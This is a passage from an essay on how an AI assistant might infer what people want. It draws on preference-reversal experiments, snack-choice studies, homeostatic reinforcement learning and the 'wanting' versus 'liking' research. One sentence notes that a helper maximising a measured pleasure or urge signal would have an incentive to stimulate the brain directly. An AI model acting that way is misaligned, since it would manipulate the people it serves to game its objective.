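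Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the bet with the big prize. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more students bid higher for the $ bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had almost nothing to do with which bet they chose (−0.03). Potential losses affected the choices but not the bids. Reversals were also less common with buying prices, since people bid less when they have to pay.

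The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they say they designed their own experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and tighter controls to remove the effect, but it persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that it also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Some conditions weaken the effect. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared individual decisions with markets while varying payment, repetition and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) credit that work with making reversals less frequent.

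*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports the most informative later test. The study examined whether the reversals come from people's choices or from the step from choosing to pricing. The $ bet gave a 25 per cent chance of £50 and the P bet an 80 per cent chance of £12, with no losses. Each of 184 people chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and various sure sums, four times per sum, so that the researchers could infer what each bet was worth to them without asking for a price. Then the same people valued the bets directly, by moving a slider to the sum at which they would stop preferring the bet to the money.

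| How the researchers found the value | Average for the $ bet | Average for the P bet | People who mostly chose the P bet but valued the $ bet more | People who did the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | £6.55 | £8.18 | 12 | 1 |
| Direct valuation | £18.32 | £8.87 | 117 | 1 |

Nearly everyone was consistent when the values came from choices, but most people contradicted themselves when the values came from the slider. Eighty-five people valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet could pay, yet chose the P bet all eight times. Across the whole group, people chose the $ bet over a sure £11 only 15 per cent of the time.

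People did not answer the slider questions carelessly, though, since those who put a high value on one $ bet also put a high value on a similar one (rank correlation 0.92). But the value someone stated for a $ bet had a correlation of only 0.17 with the value implied by her own choices. So a model of how a person prices bets predicts her prices well but her choices poorly, and the reverse is true of a model of how she chooses. Both models are supposed to measure how much she wants a bet, yet someone buying her one as a present would buy a different bet depending on which model they used.

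### Fruit next week, a Mars bar now

The form of the question changed people's answers about the bets. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) kept the question the same and varied when they asked it and how hungry people were. They visited offices, shops and a hospital in Amsterdam, said they were giving away snacks, and asked workers which one they would like in a week. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, borrelnoten (coated peanuts), Mars bars and Snickers. A week later they came back with plenty of every snack and asked again, as if the first choice had never happened. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

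Half the workers made the first choice just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also varied the time of the second visit, and told the workers in advance when it would be. There were four groups of 50. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the rates at which people changed their minds.

| First visit | Second visit | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose one on the spot |
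|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| After lunch | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | After lunch | 44% | 82% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 26% | 70% |

People allowed only partly for how hungry they would be. Those expecting a late-afternoon snack planned more chocolate and crisps. But among workers who would all be eating after lunch, those who were hungry when they planned asked for an unhealthy snack 44 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for those who had just eaten. Read and van Leeuwen call this an *intrapersonal empathy gap*, a failure to imagine one's own wants in another bodily state.

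The gap doesn't explain the last column. The workers in the bottom row had just eaten on both occasions, so they could tell what they would want from what they wanted at the time. Three-quarters of them still planned fruit, and most of those took something else when the tray arrived. In all, about 70 of the 99 or so workers who had planned fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, and about five of the others switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen compare the workers who planned fruit to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing how strong the desire is but asking their future selves to resist it.

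The hunger effect is a change of preference over time, like Maya's second possible answer, but people also predict it badly. The switch from fruit to chocolate in workers whose hunger stayed the same is harder to classify. An observer could say that their preferences change as the snack gets closer, that they wanted fruit all along and gave in, or that they wanted chocolate all along but liked planning to eat healthily.

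This experiment has had less scrutiny than the bets, and its percentages should not be assumed to hold generally. Hunger and time of day varied together, so some of the apparent effect of hunger may come from people wanting sweet things at five o'clock. People also always made the advance choice first and the immediate choice second. Other evidence supports the general pattern. In an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people could have either a chocolate bar or the answers to a quiz, and were much more likely to take the chocolate if they chose before the quiz had made them curious. The difference between what people planned to eat and what they chose on the spot is also too large and too one-sided to come from random changes of mind.

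### A true preference under the errors

Many economists who study irrational behaviour would try to infer what the workers would prefer if they made no mistakes. Critics call this *preference purification*. The analyst works out which biases affected a choice, removes their effects, and treats the remaining preference as what the person really wants. In the terms used earlier, the analyst attributes the inconsistency to the planner and keeps a single reward function.

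In Read and van Leeuwen's model, people count any benefit that is not immediate at half its value. Suppose fruit gives 25 units of benefit immediately and 200 later, while a chocolate bar gives 100 immediately and 100 later. When choosing what to eat immediately, people value fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate at 100 + 50 = 150, so they take the chocolate. When they choose a week ahead, none of the benefits are immediate, so they value fruit at 112.5 and chocolate at 100, and plan to eat fruit. If the halving is a bias, removing it leaves 225 for fruit and 200 for chocolate, so the true preference is for fruit.

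But another model fits the same choices. Suppose chocolate is really worth 150 and fruit 125, and people planning a week ahead add 40 to fruit because they like to think of themselves as healthy eaters. They plan to eat fruit, which they value at 165, but when the time comes they eat chocolate, which they value at 150, exactly as before. Removing this bias leaves a true preference for chocolate.

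Hunger causes a similar difficulty. Read and van Leeuwen hold that when a decision has delayed consequences, what matters is what the person will prefer when those consequences arrive. That is a sensible reason to discount a hungry person's plans for a snack after lunch. But if the principle also applied to timing, it would usually favour chocolate, because that is what people usually want when the snacks are in front of them.

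The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more general objection in 2016. They argued that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. They imagined a man called Joe who takes cake in a cafeteria because it is at the front of the display, but would have taken fruit if that had been at the front. If Joe had unlimited powers of reasoning but the same feelings, he would still find whatever is at the front more appealing. He would have made no error of logic to correct, so better reasoning wouldn't tell him whether he truly prefers cake or fruit.

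The objection fits the snack data well. A worker who takes a Mars bar at five o'clock knows what a Mars bar is and has not miscalculated anything. The objection is weaker when someone is plainly mistaken, as when a person walks to a café that has closed. The bets fall between these two cases. People who value a bet at £18 and then choose £11 over it would probably lower their valuation if someone pointed this out, and the pull of the £50 prize looks much like an ordinary error. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline for convenience but decline to call them the true preferences.

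### Rankings that no context contradicts

If nobody can say which choices are mistakes, one option is to keep only the preferences that no choice contradicts. In standard economics, choosing x when y is available reveals a preference for x over y, and this method works as long as people never also choose y when x is available. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) replaced this with a stricter relation, P*, that still works when people choose inconsistently. Roughly, x P* y holds if and only if the person never chooses y in any context where x is available.

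P* never runs in a circle, provided the person always chooses something. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that she is offered all three. She can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. She would have to choose nothing, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that P* makes as many distinctions as any standard of welfare can without overruling what the person chose.

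In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach by pointing out that it needs no assumptions about hidden objectives, which may be impossible to verify. An analyst doesn't have to decide whether the worker's plan or her snack reflects her true objectives.

P* does not rank fruit against unhealthy snacks for the roughly 75 workers who changed their minds, because each of them chose fruit once and something unhealthy once. It ranks an unhealthy snack above fruit for about 95 workers and fruit above an unhealthy snack for about 30. Even these rankings rest on only two choices per worker. More observation can leave the analyst with fewer rankings, because more workers would have contradicted themselves if Read and van Leeuwen had gone back at other hours.

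The relation P* works better for the bets. Of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, 127 chose the P bet all eight times. P* still ranks the P bet first for these people, because setting a price is not a choice between two bets. But P* fails on the value of the $ bet in pounds, because a person who moves the slider to £18 has in effect chosen the bet over £11, and later takes the £11 in a straight choice.

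Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that other evidence shows to be suspect, such as those of someone who misread the label. P* then ranks more pairs of options, but each exclusion needs a reason, and for the snacks the possible reasons are the ones that purification left unsettled. An assistant could safely use P* as a list of things not to do. If Maya has never chosen camomile when coffee was on offer, the assistant shouldn't bring her camomile instead of coffee. But when someone is torn between two options, which is when she might want advice, the list rules out neither of them.

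### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic instead suggested that the reversals may occur because people often have no ranking to report and form one when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. A question about money makes them think of the prize, while a choice between two bets makes them think of the odds. On this account, neither answer distorts an underlying preference, because people don't have existing preferences about many unfamiliar options.

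This explains why hunger and timing affect snack choices so much. A worker who has just had lunch constructs her answer from different considerations than one who hasn't eaten for five hours. But the construction must follow rules. If nothing guided people's answers, about as many should have switched to fruit as away from it, but about five switched to fruit and 70 switched away. The first answer may also have influenced the second. Read and van Leeuwen noticed that groups who planned more fruit also ate more of it, and suggested that a plan to eat well helps a little even though most people break it. They found this pattern only after the fact, and people who plan to eat fruit may simply like it more.

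If answers depend this much on the asking, the way an assistant asks a question partly determines which preference it finds. A snack service that took orders after lunch for the following week's lunch break would conclude that its customers want fruit, but if it came round with a tray at five o'clock, it would conclude that they want chocolate. Customers' actual choices would support either conclusion. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend this point to AI in general, arguing that systems people use every day inevitably help to form what those people want, so developers should take responsibility for how preferences change as well as for whether the system satisfies them.

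The construction account has limits. Its proponents' own review of the evidence shows that making a choice changes what people want mainly when their preference was already weak or uncertain. Someone with a peanut allergy, for example, will turn down peanuts at any time of day, however the question is phrased.

### Preferences in layers

Kanwal and Tran also propose that people have several kinds of preference at once. *Short-term wants* are for comfort, pleasure or relief. *Instrumental goals* are means to an end, and people readily swap one means for another. *Identity* covers longer commitments, including people's ideas of what sort of person they are. *Values* are broad and fairly stable, such as security or achievement. Maya's wish for a coffee would be a short-term want, or an instrumental goal if any source of caffeine would do. Her view of herself as someone who meets deadlines is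 part of her identity.

The layers offer a natural explanation for the snack results. The desire for a Mars bar is a short-term want, strongest when the bar is within reach. The plan to eat fruit comes from a commitment to being healthy, which has more influence when the snack is a week away. On this explanation, both models of the worker describe something real about her.

This layered scheme describes the choices more than it is tested by them. Read and van Leeuwen did not ask anybody about their identity or values, so we can assign the fruit to a higher layer only because it seems to belong there. A worker might have planned an apple because she was full and a Mars bar sounded sickly. Hunger also affected choices for the following week, so short-term wants influence plans that are supposed to belong to the upper layers. The scheme also gives no rule for which layer should take priority.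 Few people would want their values to always outrank their wants, as the word "higher" suggests they should, because they would then never eat chocolate.

### One person or many?

After Steiner published his account of conflicting models, a reader suggested simplifying it by dropping the word "model" and saying that a person has lots of preferences, which don't always agree, especially in unfamiliar situations. The reader thought nearly everything Steiner had said would still make sense. His example was the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram by diverting it towards one. The reader dislikes killing people and likes saving lives, and in this case the two preferences conflict. He called this basically a "subagent" view, on which a mind contains several smaller agents with their own aims.

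Subagent models are attractive partly because they can make odd behaviour look reasonable. *Why Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when she has pepperoni, and the reverse when she has mushroom. No utility function over toppings describes her, yet nobody can exploit her, because she keeps what she has. Her behaviour fits a model with two subagents, one that prefers pepperoni and one that prefers mushroom, in which she trades only if both agree.

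The snack choices don't fit a model in which a healthy subagent and a greedy one each have a veto, because workers who had planned to take fruit would then have kept to that plan. Many did feel that they ought to take what they had first chosen, but most of them switched anyway. To fit the data, the model has to give the greedy subagent more power whenever food is near, which is the same bias described differently.

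Steiner accepted the reader's rephrasing but not the idea of subagents. Any physical system can be described in several ways without containing several agents. The thermostat can be modelled as wanting a warm house or as wanting a warm sensor, and these two models don't negotiate with each other. He thought people do sometimes behave like a group of agents, as when they reward themselves for doing chores or hide tempting food from themselves, but his preferences about the tram were not like that. He would not settle the matter with a trade in which he pulled the lever one way for a while and the other way the rest of the time. Most people who talk about subagents have in mind a couple of dozen fairly distinct characters, while he imagined something like ten thousand overlapping models.

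The reader replied that Steiner had missed his point. He said Steiner was thinking about how an AI system would model what a person wants, while the reader was thinking about the mechanisms that produce human motivation and had meant only that the two discussions were parallel. Steiner still didn't think the parallel was very deep.

The disagreement matters in practice for Maya's assistant. If she hides the coffee pods at midnight and looks for them at three, she is treating her other self as an opponent, and an assistant that knows where the pods are has to choose which self to help. If she only gives different answers at different hours, the assistant has no separate parties to bargain with, and describing her as subagents adds nothing to the two models it already has.

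## Physiological accounts of wanting

Maya gives her two answers about coffee in different physical states. By 3 p.m. she has gone several hours without caffeine, and at midnight she has enough of it in her blood to keep her awake. A model that tracked her blood and brain might predict both answers without identifying which one expresses her goals. Steiner thinks anyone who tries to predict people across enough circumstances will end up with such a model.

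### From fruit to Doritos to heroin

Steiner uses himself as an example. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants to eat fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are also available, he eats those instead, so an observer has to conclude that he wants things that taste good. If somebody pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave like someone who wants more heroin, which a model of his anatomy and chemistry predicts but a model of his tastes doesn't. As with the thermostat, each new environment calls for a more concrete model.

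Steiner thinks the fruit model failed only because Doritos lie outside its domain of validity. He rejects the view that the Doritos revealed what he had wanted all along. He concludes that programmers cannot just tell a computer to assume that humans are agents and infer their values, because there is no true level of description to find.

At each lower level, the model predicts Steiner's behaviour in more environments but is a worse guide to helping him. A helper using the first model would fill his kitchen with fruit, one using the second would fill it with crisps, and one using the third would bring him heroin.

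Heroin's effects also vary more than the example suggests. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 per cent of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. A chemical model can predict what a particular person will do only if it includes her genes, her history of stress and the setting in which she takes the drug.

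### Reward as the reduction of a need

Most reinforcement learning models take rewards as given, so the modeller simply writes down how much a drink is worth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate the reward from the state of the body. They describe the body as a list of regulated quantities, such as temperature and glucose, each with a *set point*, the level that the body tries to maintain. The *drive* is a measure of how far the body is from its set points:

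D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point, while n and m determine how steeply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

If n is 4, m is 2 and only one quantity is off its set point, the drive is the square of that quantity's distance from its set point. Suppose an animal's water level has a set point of 10, and a drink adds 2 units.

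| Level before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The drink and the set point are the same in every row. In this model, the animal has a constant preference for a water level of 10, but an observer who didn't know its current level would think its preference for water came and went.

Other needs also affect the reward. If the animal's food level is 6 units below its set point, the drink that gave a reward of 12 in the first row gives only about 3.2, because hunger now accounts for most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin chose this form of the equation partly because real needs compete in this way; for example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

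They also proved that an animal that maximises these rewards keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, as long as it discounts the future. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the rewards along any path to the set point add up to the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the drives on the way. The starting drive is fixed, so more reward means less deviation. Suppose an animal at level 6 can reach its set point of 10 through either 8 or 2. Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 16, even though the second involves severe dehydration. With γ at 0.9, the first gives 15.6 and the second 9.6.

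An animal can also act before it has any need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Someone who drinks coffee before her headache starts may be doing something similar, so the absence of a headache doesn't rule out a physiological explanation of her drinking it.

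Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will reduce the drive. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs, even though the water satisfied their thirst either way. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

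The theory can account for Steiner's Doritos too. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to its reward, and their simulated animals then eat past their set point. If distance from the set point is squared, the bonus changes behaviour exactly as raising the set point by T/(2K) would, where K is the amount of nutrition in a portion, or as making the animal underestimate its own level by that amount would. If T is 4 and K is 2, an animal with a set point of 10 and a fondness for tasty food behaves just like one with a set point of 11, or like one with a set point of 10 that registers its level as 8 when it is 9. A helper might treat the extra food as a pleasure in the first case, a need in the second and a mistake in the third. Wants therefore remain hard to separate from errors even in a model of the body.

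The theory applies only to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends it to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* to eating over longer periods. Keramati and Gutkin describe social rewards and novelty as a key future challenge, and their equations do not yet cover the value Maya places on finishing a report.

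### "Wanting" without "liking"

Keramati and Gutkin's theory, like ordinary reinforcement learning, uses a single number for reward. But Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have found evidence that the brain separates wanting a reward from enjoying it. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that this surprised him, because in the 1980s he and most of his colleagues thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure.

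Researchers have measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. The researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains, and the rats never again chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward. But they still licked their lips when a sweet solution ran into their mouths, which they should not have done if dopamine produced pleasure. They could also learn to dislike the taste. In other rats, stimulating the dopamine system made them pursue and eat more food without showing any more pleasure in it.

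Robinson and Berridge call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". In quotation marks, "wanting" means an urge that a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette, can trigger. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that this urge differs from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal in mind. "Wanting" and "liking" can also occur separately in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting one.

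Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction builds on this. In vulnerable people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues, sometimes for years. "Wanting" therefore grows while "liking" stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

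The pull can also affect people's choices without their noticing it, so asking them why they chose something may not reveal it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both were placebos and that they were sampling them equally.

### Reading preferences from a reward signal

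The rats without dopamine are a good argument for having a helper measure these signals directly, if it can. A helper that judged the rats only by their choices would conclude that they wanted nothing and let them starve, while one that could measure their "liking" would feed them.

But inferring preferences from "wanting" could be disastrous. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala in rats whenever the rats encountered a metal rod that gave mild electric shocks. The rats repeatedly returned to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge say the shocks remained unpleasant. A helper that took the dopamine system's response as the rats' preference would keep bringing them the rod.

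Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients crave far more of another Parkinson's drug, L-dopa, than their doctors prescribe. In these patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it. A decoder trained on dopamine release could therefore predict behaviour very well, but a system that used it to satisfy someone's preferences could still give her more of what she is trying to give up.

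Using "liking" instead of "wanting" would not solve the problem, because people care about things other than pleasure. A helper that maximised either signal would also have an incentive to stimulate the brain directly, an example of Goodhart's law.

Wanting and liking are probably less separate in people than in rats. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, volunteers who took a drug that blocks opioids, chemicals usually linked to liking, gave lower ratings for how much they wanted everyday items such as batteries and candles. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that a single specification of a goal accounts for both the effort to get a reward and the feeling when it arrives, so the two would not have had to evolve separately. Even if wanting and liking do share one specification, drugs and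 electrodes can make them diverge, and a helper that reads brain signals has to handle those cases.

Addiction also shows that a chemical model doesn't make the goal-directed one redundant. Someone who needs heroin has to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase, often in difficult circumstances. Robinson and Berridge use the ingenuity this takes as evidence against theories that treat addiction as mere habit. Chemistry helps explain why the goal is so strong, but an observer who wants to know where the user will go this afternoon should still ask what she is trying to get and where she thinks she can get it.

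### Reward, learned value and the way a choice is divided

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) asks in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* where a person's values would be if the brain worked by reinforcement learning, and considers three places. One is the reward, such as the pleasure of eating an ice cream. Another is the learned value of an action, such as ordering one, which brings no reward until the ice cream arrives. The third is the *state space*, the way a person divides the world into situations and options before giving any of them a value.

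Learned value can differ from reward because it takes time to update. In a simple version of the standard rule, the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the latest reward. If a drink has usually given a reward of 12 and today gives 4, a learner that moves its estimate halfway now expects 8. Until the estimate catches up, the learner will work harder for the drink than its current reward justifies.

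Aronowitz's argument for the third place begins with Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings and conscious thoughts are secular. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different lunch.

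One explanation is that state spaces only reflect values. An engineer building a robot to walk through hedge mazes can set its rewards first, then choose the simplified map that gives the best decisions for the least computation. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that finds the exit needs only a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its map, but the map adds nothing to what the robot values, because the engineer derived the map from the rewards.

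Aronowitz argues that people are different because their divisions also come from language, culture and their own past. For example, French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changes direction, a difference that matches how the two languages use verbs. These sources are systematic, and current rewards don't determine their effects. She concludes that the state space is part of what a person values. On this view, Masha is ambivalent and could resolve her ambivalence by changing either her habits of thought or her explicit values.

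The evidence supports the first part of this argument better than the second. How people divide up a video is weak evidence of what they care about, and Aronowitz knows of no experiments on whether abandoned values survive in the way people divide their options. In her example, Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds, but when buying windows he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating would protect birds more. Aronowitz says his values conflict, but it seems more natural to say that he overlooked the coating, since he would presumably be glad of a reminder. Her description would fit better if he were reminded and didn't care.

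Even if state spaces aren't values, they affect which preference an observer finds. An assistant that asks Maya "Coffee or tea?" has already limited her options to two drinks, so her answer cannot show that she would rather have a nap.

### Maya's caffeine

We can use Keramati and Gutkin's equations to quantify Maya's shortage of caffeine. Suppose caffeine is a regulated quantity with a set point of 10, and she is at 6. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a coffee that adds 4 units gives a reward of 16, while a tea that adds 2 gives 12. Tea gives her three-quarters of the reward for half the caffeine because the first units reduce the drive most.

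A caffeine tablet that adds 4 units would do as much for her body as the coffee. But if reward depends on taste, the tablet is like water sent straight to the stomach, and might cure her headache without satisfying her urge for a coffee. Decaf would do the reverse. An assistant that wants to satisfy her physiological preference has to decide whether that means her caffeine level or her reward signal. (Maya also knows what the tablet does, so she might choose it anyway.)

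Maya's taste for coffee may itself come from the caffeine. *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* describes earlier studies in which people in caffeine withdrawal came to like a new drink more after having it a few times, if it contained caffeine. Part of her enjoyment of the flavour could be learned from the times coffee relieved her withdrawal.

Coffee may also show the split between "wanting" and "liking". Koranyi, Brückner and colleagues tested this in *Dissociation between wanting and liking for coffee in heavy drinkers* (2020), inferring attitudes from how people sorted pictures and words. The sample was 56 students, 24 of whom drank more than three cups a day, according to Rutgers' *That Caffeine Fix*. The heavy drinkers wanted coffee much more than the light drinkers did, but according to the British Psychological Society, the two groups liked it about equally little.

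That result is tentative. Daily Coffee News' *Want vs Like Research Applies Addiction Theory to Coffee Drinkers* (2020) notes that a 2017 study found no such split. The validity of this type of test is also in doubt. In *Heavy social drinkers score higher on implicit wanting and liking for alcohol* (2015), Tibboel, De Houwer and colleagues found that alcohol-dependent patients scored no differently from light drinkers on a similar test, and concluded that it was not a valid measure of either "wanting" or "liking".

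Researchers at the University of Sussex also asked people directly how much they wanted and liked coffee. In a study presented as a conference poster, *Effects of Habitual Caffeine Consumption and Deprivation on Wanting and Liking*, they gave tea with or without 100 milligrams of caffeine to 32 people who drank at least two coffees a day and 32 who drank less than one. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which tea had caffeine. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for the regular drinkers, but having just had caffeine made no difference. An online survey of 441 people found no effect of deprivation either. If Maya resembles these people, a caffeine shortage may not be the main reason she asks for coffee at three, and a caffeine tablet would be a worse substitute than if it were.

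Habit also affects what Maya's body needs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that shifts with experience could explain drug tolerance. If daily coffee moved Maya's set point from 10 to 12, a cup that used to be enough would leave her 2 units short. An assistant could bring her more coffee or help her cut down until the set point fell again. Either would bring her body to its set point, so the physiological account gives no reason to prefer one.

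### The case for using brain data

The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that economics should use this kind of evidence. In *Neuroeconomics* (2004), they drew on the work on "wanting" to question the assumption that people are better off when they get what they choose. They also attributed much of people's caution about risk to immediate fear, which they traced largely to the amygdala. If that is right, someone who turns down a good investment while frightened may not place a low value on the money.

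Brain data might therefore help with the problem of unknown planners, for example by helping to show whether someone who buys doughnuts on sight prefers them or is giving in to temptation. A sharp brain response to the shop sign, without much pleasure in the doughnut, would be some evidence for temptation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, goes further and considers using data about the brain's activity and structure to infer its loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces. If a system could identify which rewards are built into people, it could better predict how they would respond to something new.

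Models that link bodily states to learning are a step towards a physiological account of wanting. For example, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's current needs. But such models mostly explain rewards like food and salt, and the source of someone's wish to be a good colleague is much harder to find.

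Brain signals also depend on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically crave cigarettes only towards the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to smoke. Robinson and Berridge think something similar explains why some brain scans of cocaine users show an overactive dopamine response and others a weak one. The response is strong when users prepare the drug with their usual equipment, and weak when nothing in the laboratory reminds them of it. A decoder calibrated in an ordinary scanner could therefore miss urges that someone feels at home, so we still need to know the domain of validity of a model based on brain signals.

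### The case against

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied to Camerer and colleagues in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). They accept that psychology can inspire economic models, but argue that evidence about the brain cannot refute them, because the models make predictions about choices and not about physiology. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides on their argument, uses risk aversion as an example. Economists call someone risk averse if her utility curve bends in a certain way, regardless of the activity in her amygdala.

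They also argue that brain data are unnecessary. An economist can test models that predict different choices by observing what people choose, and differences between models that predict the same choices don't matter for an economist's purposes.

Other researchers have challenged both points. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, say that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information while accepting others. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of its theory have content that no choice could reveal.

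The second argument has a more basic problem for anyone building an assistant, because two models that predict the same choices can lead the assistant to give different help. For example, the two explanations of the doughnuts lead to different advice when someone asks whether to put the shop on her route. Her assistant has to account for that difference, although an economist forecasting doughnut sales can ignore it.

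Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is stronger if we read it as a warning that brain data don't by themselves show what counts as a preference. McMaster and Novorese make the related point in *Neuroeconomics* that any test of a neuroeconomic claim also relies on auxiliary assumptions. A scan might show that the doughnut shop triggers a surge of dopamine, but someone still has to decide whether to count the surge as a want or as interference with one.

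The difficulty is greatest at the lowest level of description. If a model tracked every particle in Maya's body and predicted everything she did, we could still give it a reward function that awards her 1 point whenever her particles obey the laws of physics. They always do, so she would get the point whether or not she had coffee, and even if the building were on fire. Despite its perfect predictions, the model would be useless to an assistant, because nothing the assistant did could go against the preferences it assigned her.

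### Could a physiological model predict its own invention?

One reader of Steiner's post on fruit and heroin objected that such models leave out the people who make them. The reader argued that people who merely responded to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, the mathematics of devices, like thermostats, that measure the gap between the current state and a target and act to close it. A model of humans that could predict its own invention would have to treat at least some humans as agents. Anyone who builds an AI system also wants something from it, so the builder is already an agent for this discussion.

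Steiner asked about a microscopic model that reproduced everything people do without reference to desires. The reader conceded that the model would predict the invention of physics, given enough computing power, but said that no human could make that prediction from physics without some concept of agency.

Steiner then suggested an intermediate model with psychological parts. Several of these parts would share the role that a "want" plays in a goal-directed model, and they might reinforce or counteract one another depending on the context. Such a model could reproduce everything people say about what they want, even though no single part represented wanting.

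The reader answered with chess. Anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent, because he wants to win and is good at it. To predict this by simulating the parts of his mind, one would need to play chess as well as he does. The intentional stance can predict roughly where a person will end up using much less computation than the person uses to get there. (Statistics on past games would give the same prediction, as the reader pointed out, but they wouldn't come from the mechanical model.)

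This is a good reason for assistants to keep a goal-directed model even if they have a physiological one. Someone who knows that Maya wants to finish her report by six can predict that it will probably be done by then, even if they can't predict a sentence of it. Steiner agrees that people want things in the sense that models with wants are useful for predicting them, but he denies that a person's physical state makes one such model the right one. The chess example doesn't refute him, because it works equally well if several different models of Kasparov's goals all predict that he will win.

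## Can prediction and simplicity pick the right level?

Steiner denies that anything in Maya's body makes one model of her goals the right one, but an assistant still has to use some model. Scientists usually choose between models by asking how well each one predicts and how complicated it is. Steiner suggested combining the two in a score:

score = bits of prediction gained − bits needed to describe the model

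An observer who knows nothing about Maya needs one bit to record each of her yes/no choices. An observer with a good model of her can keep a shorter record, because they expect most of her choices. The number of bits saved measures how much the model improves prediction. The observer then subtracts the length of the model's description from this saving, so a complicated model has to save more bits to score as well as a simple one.

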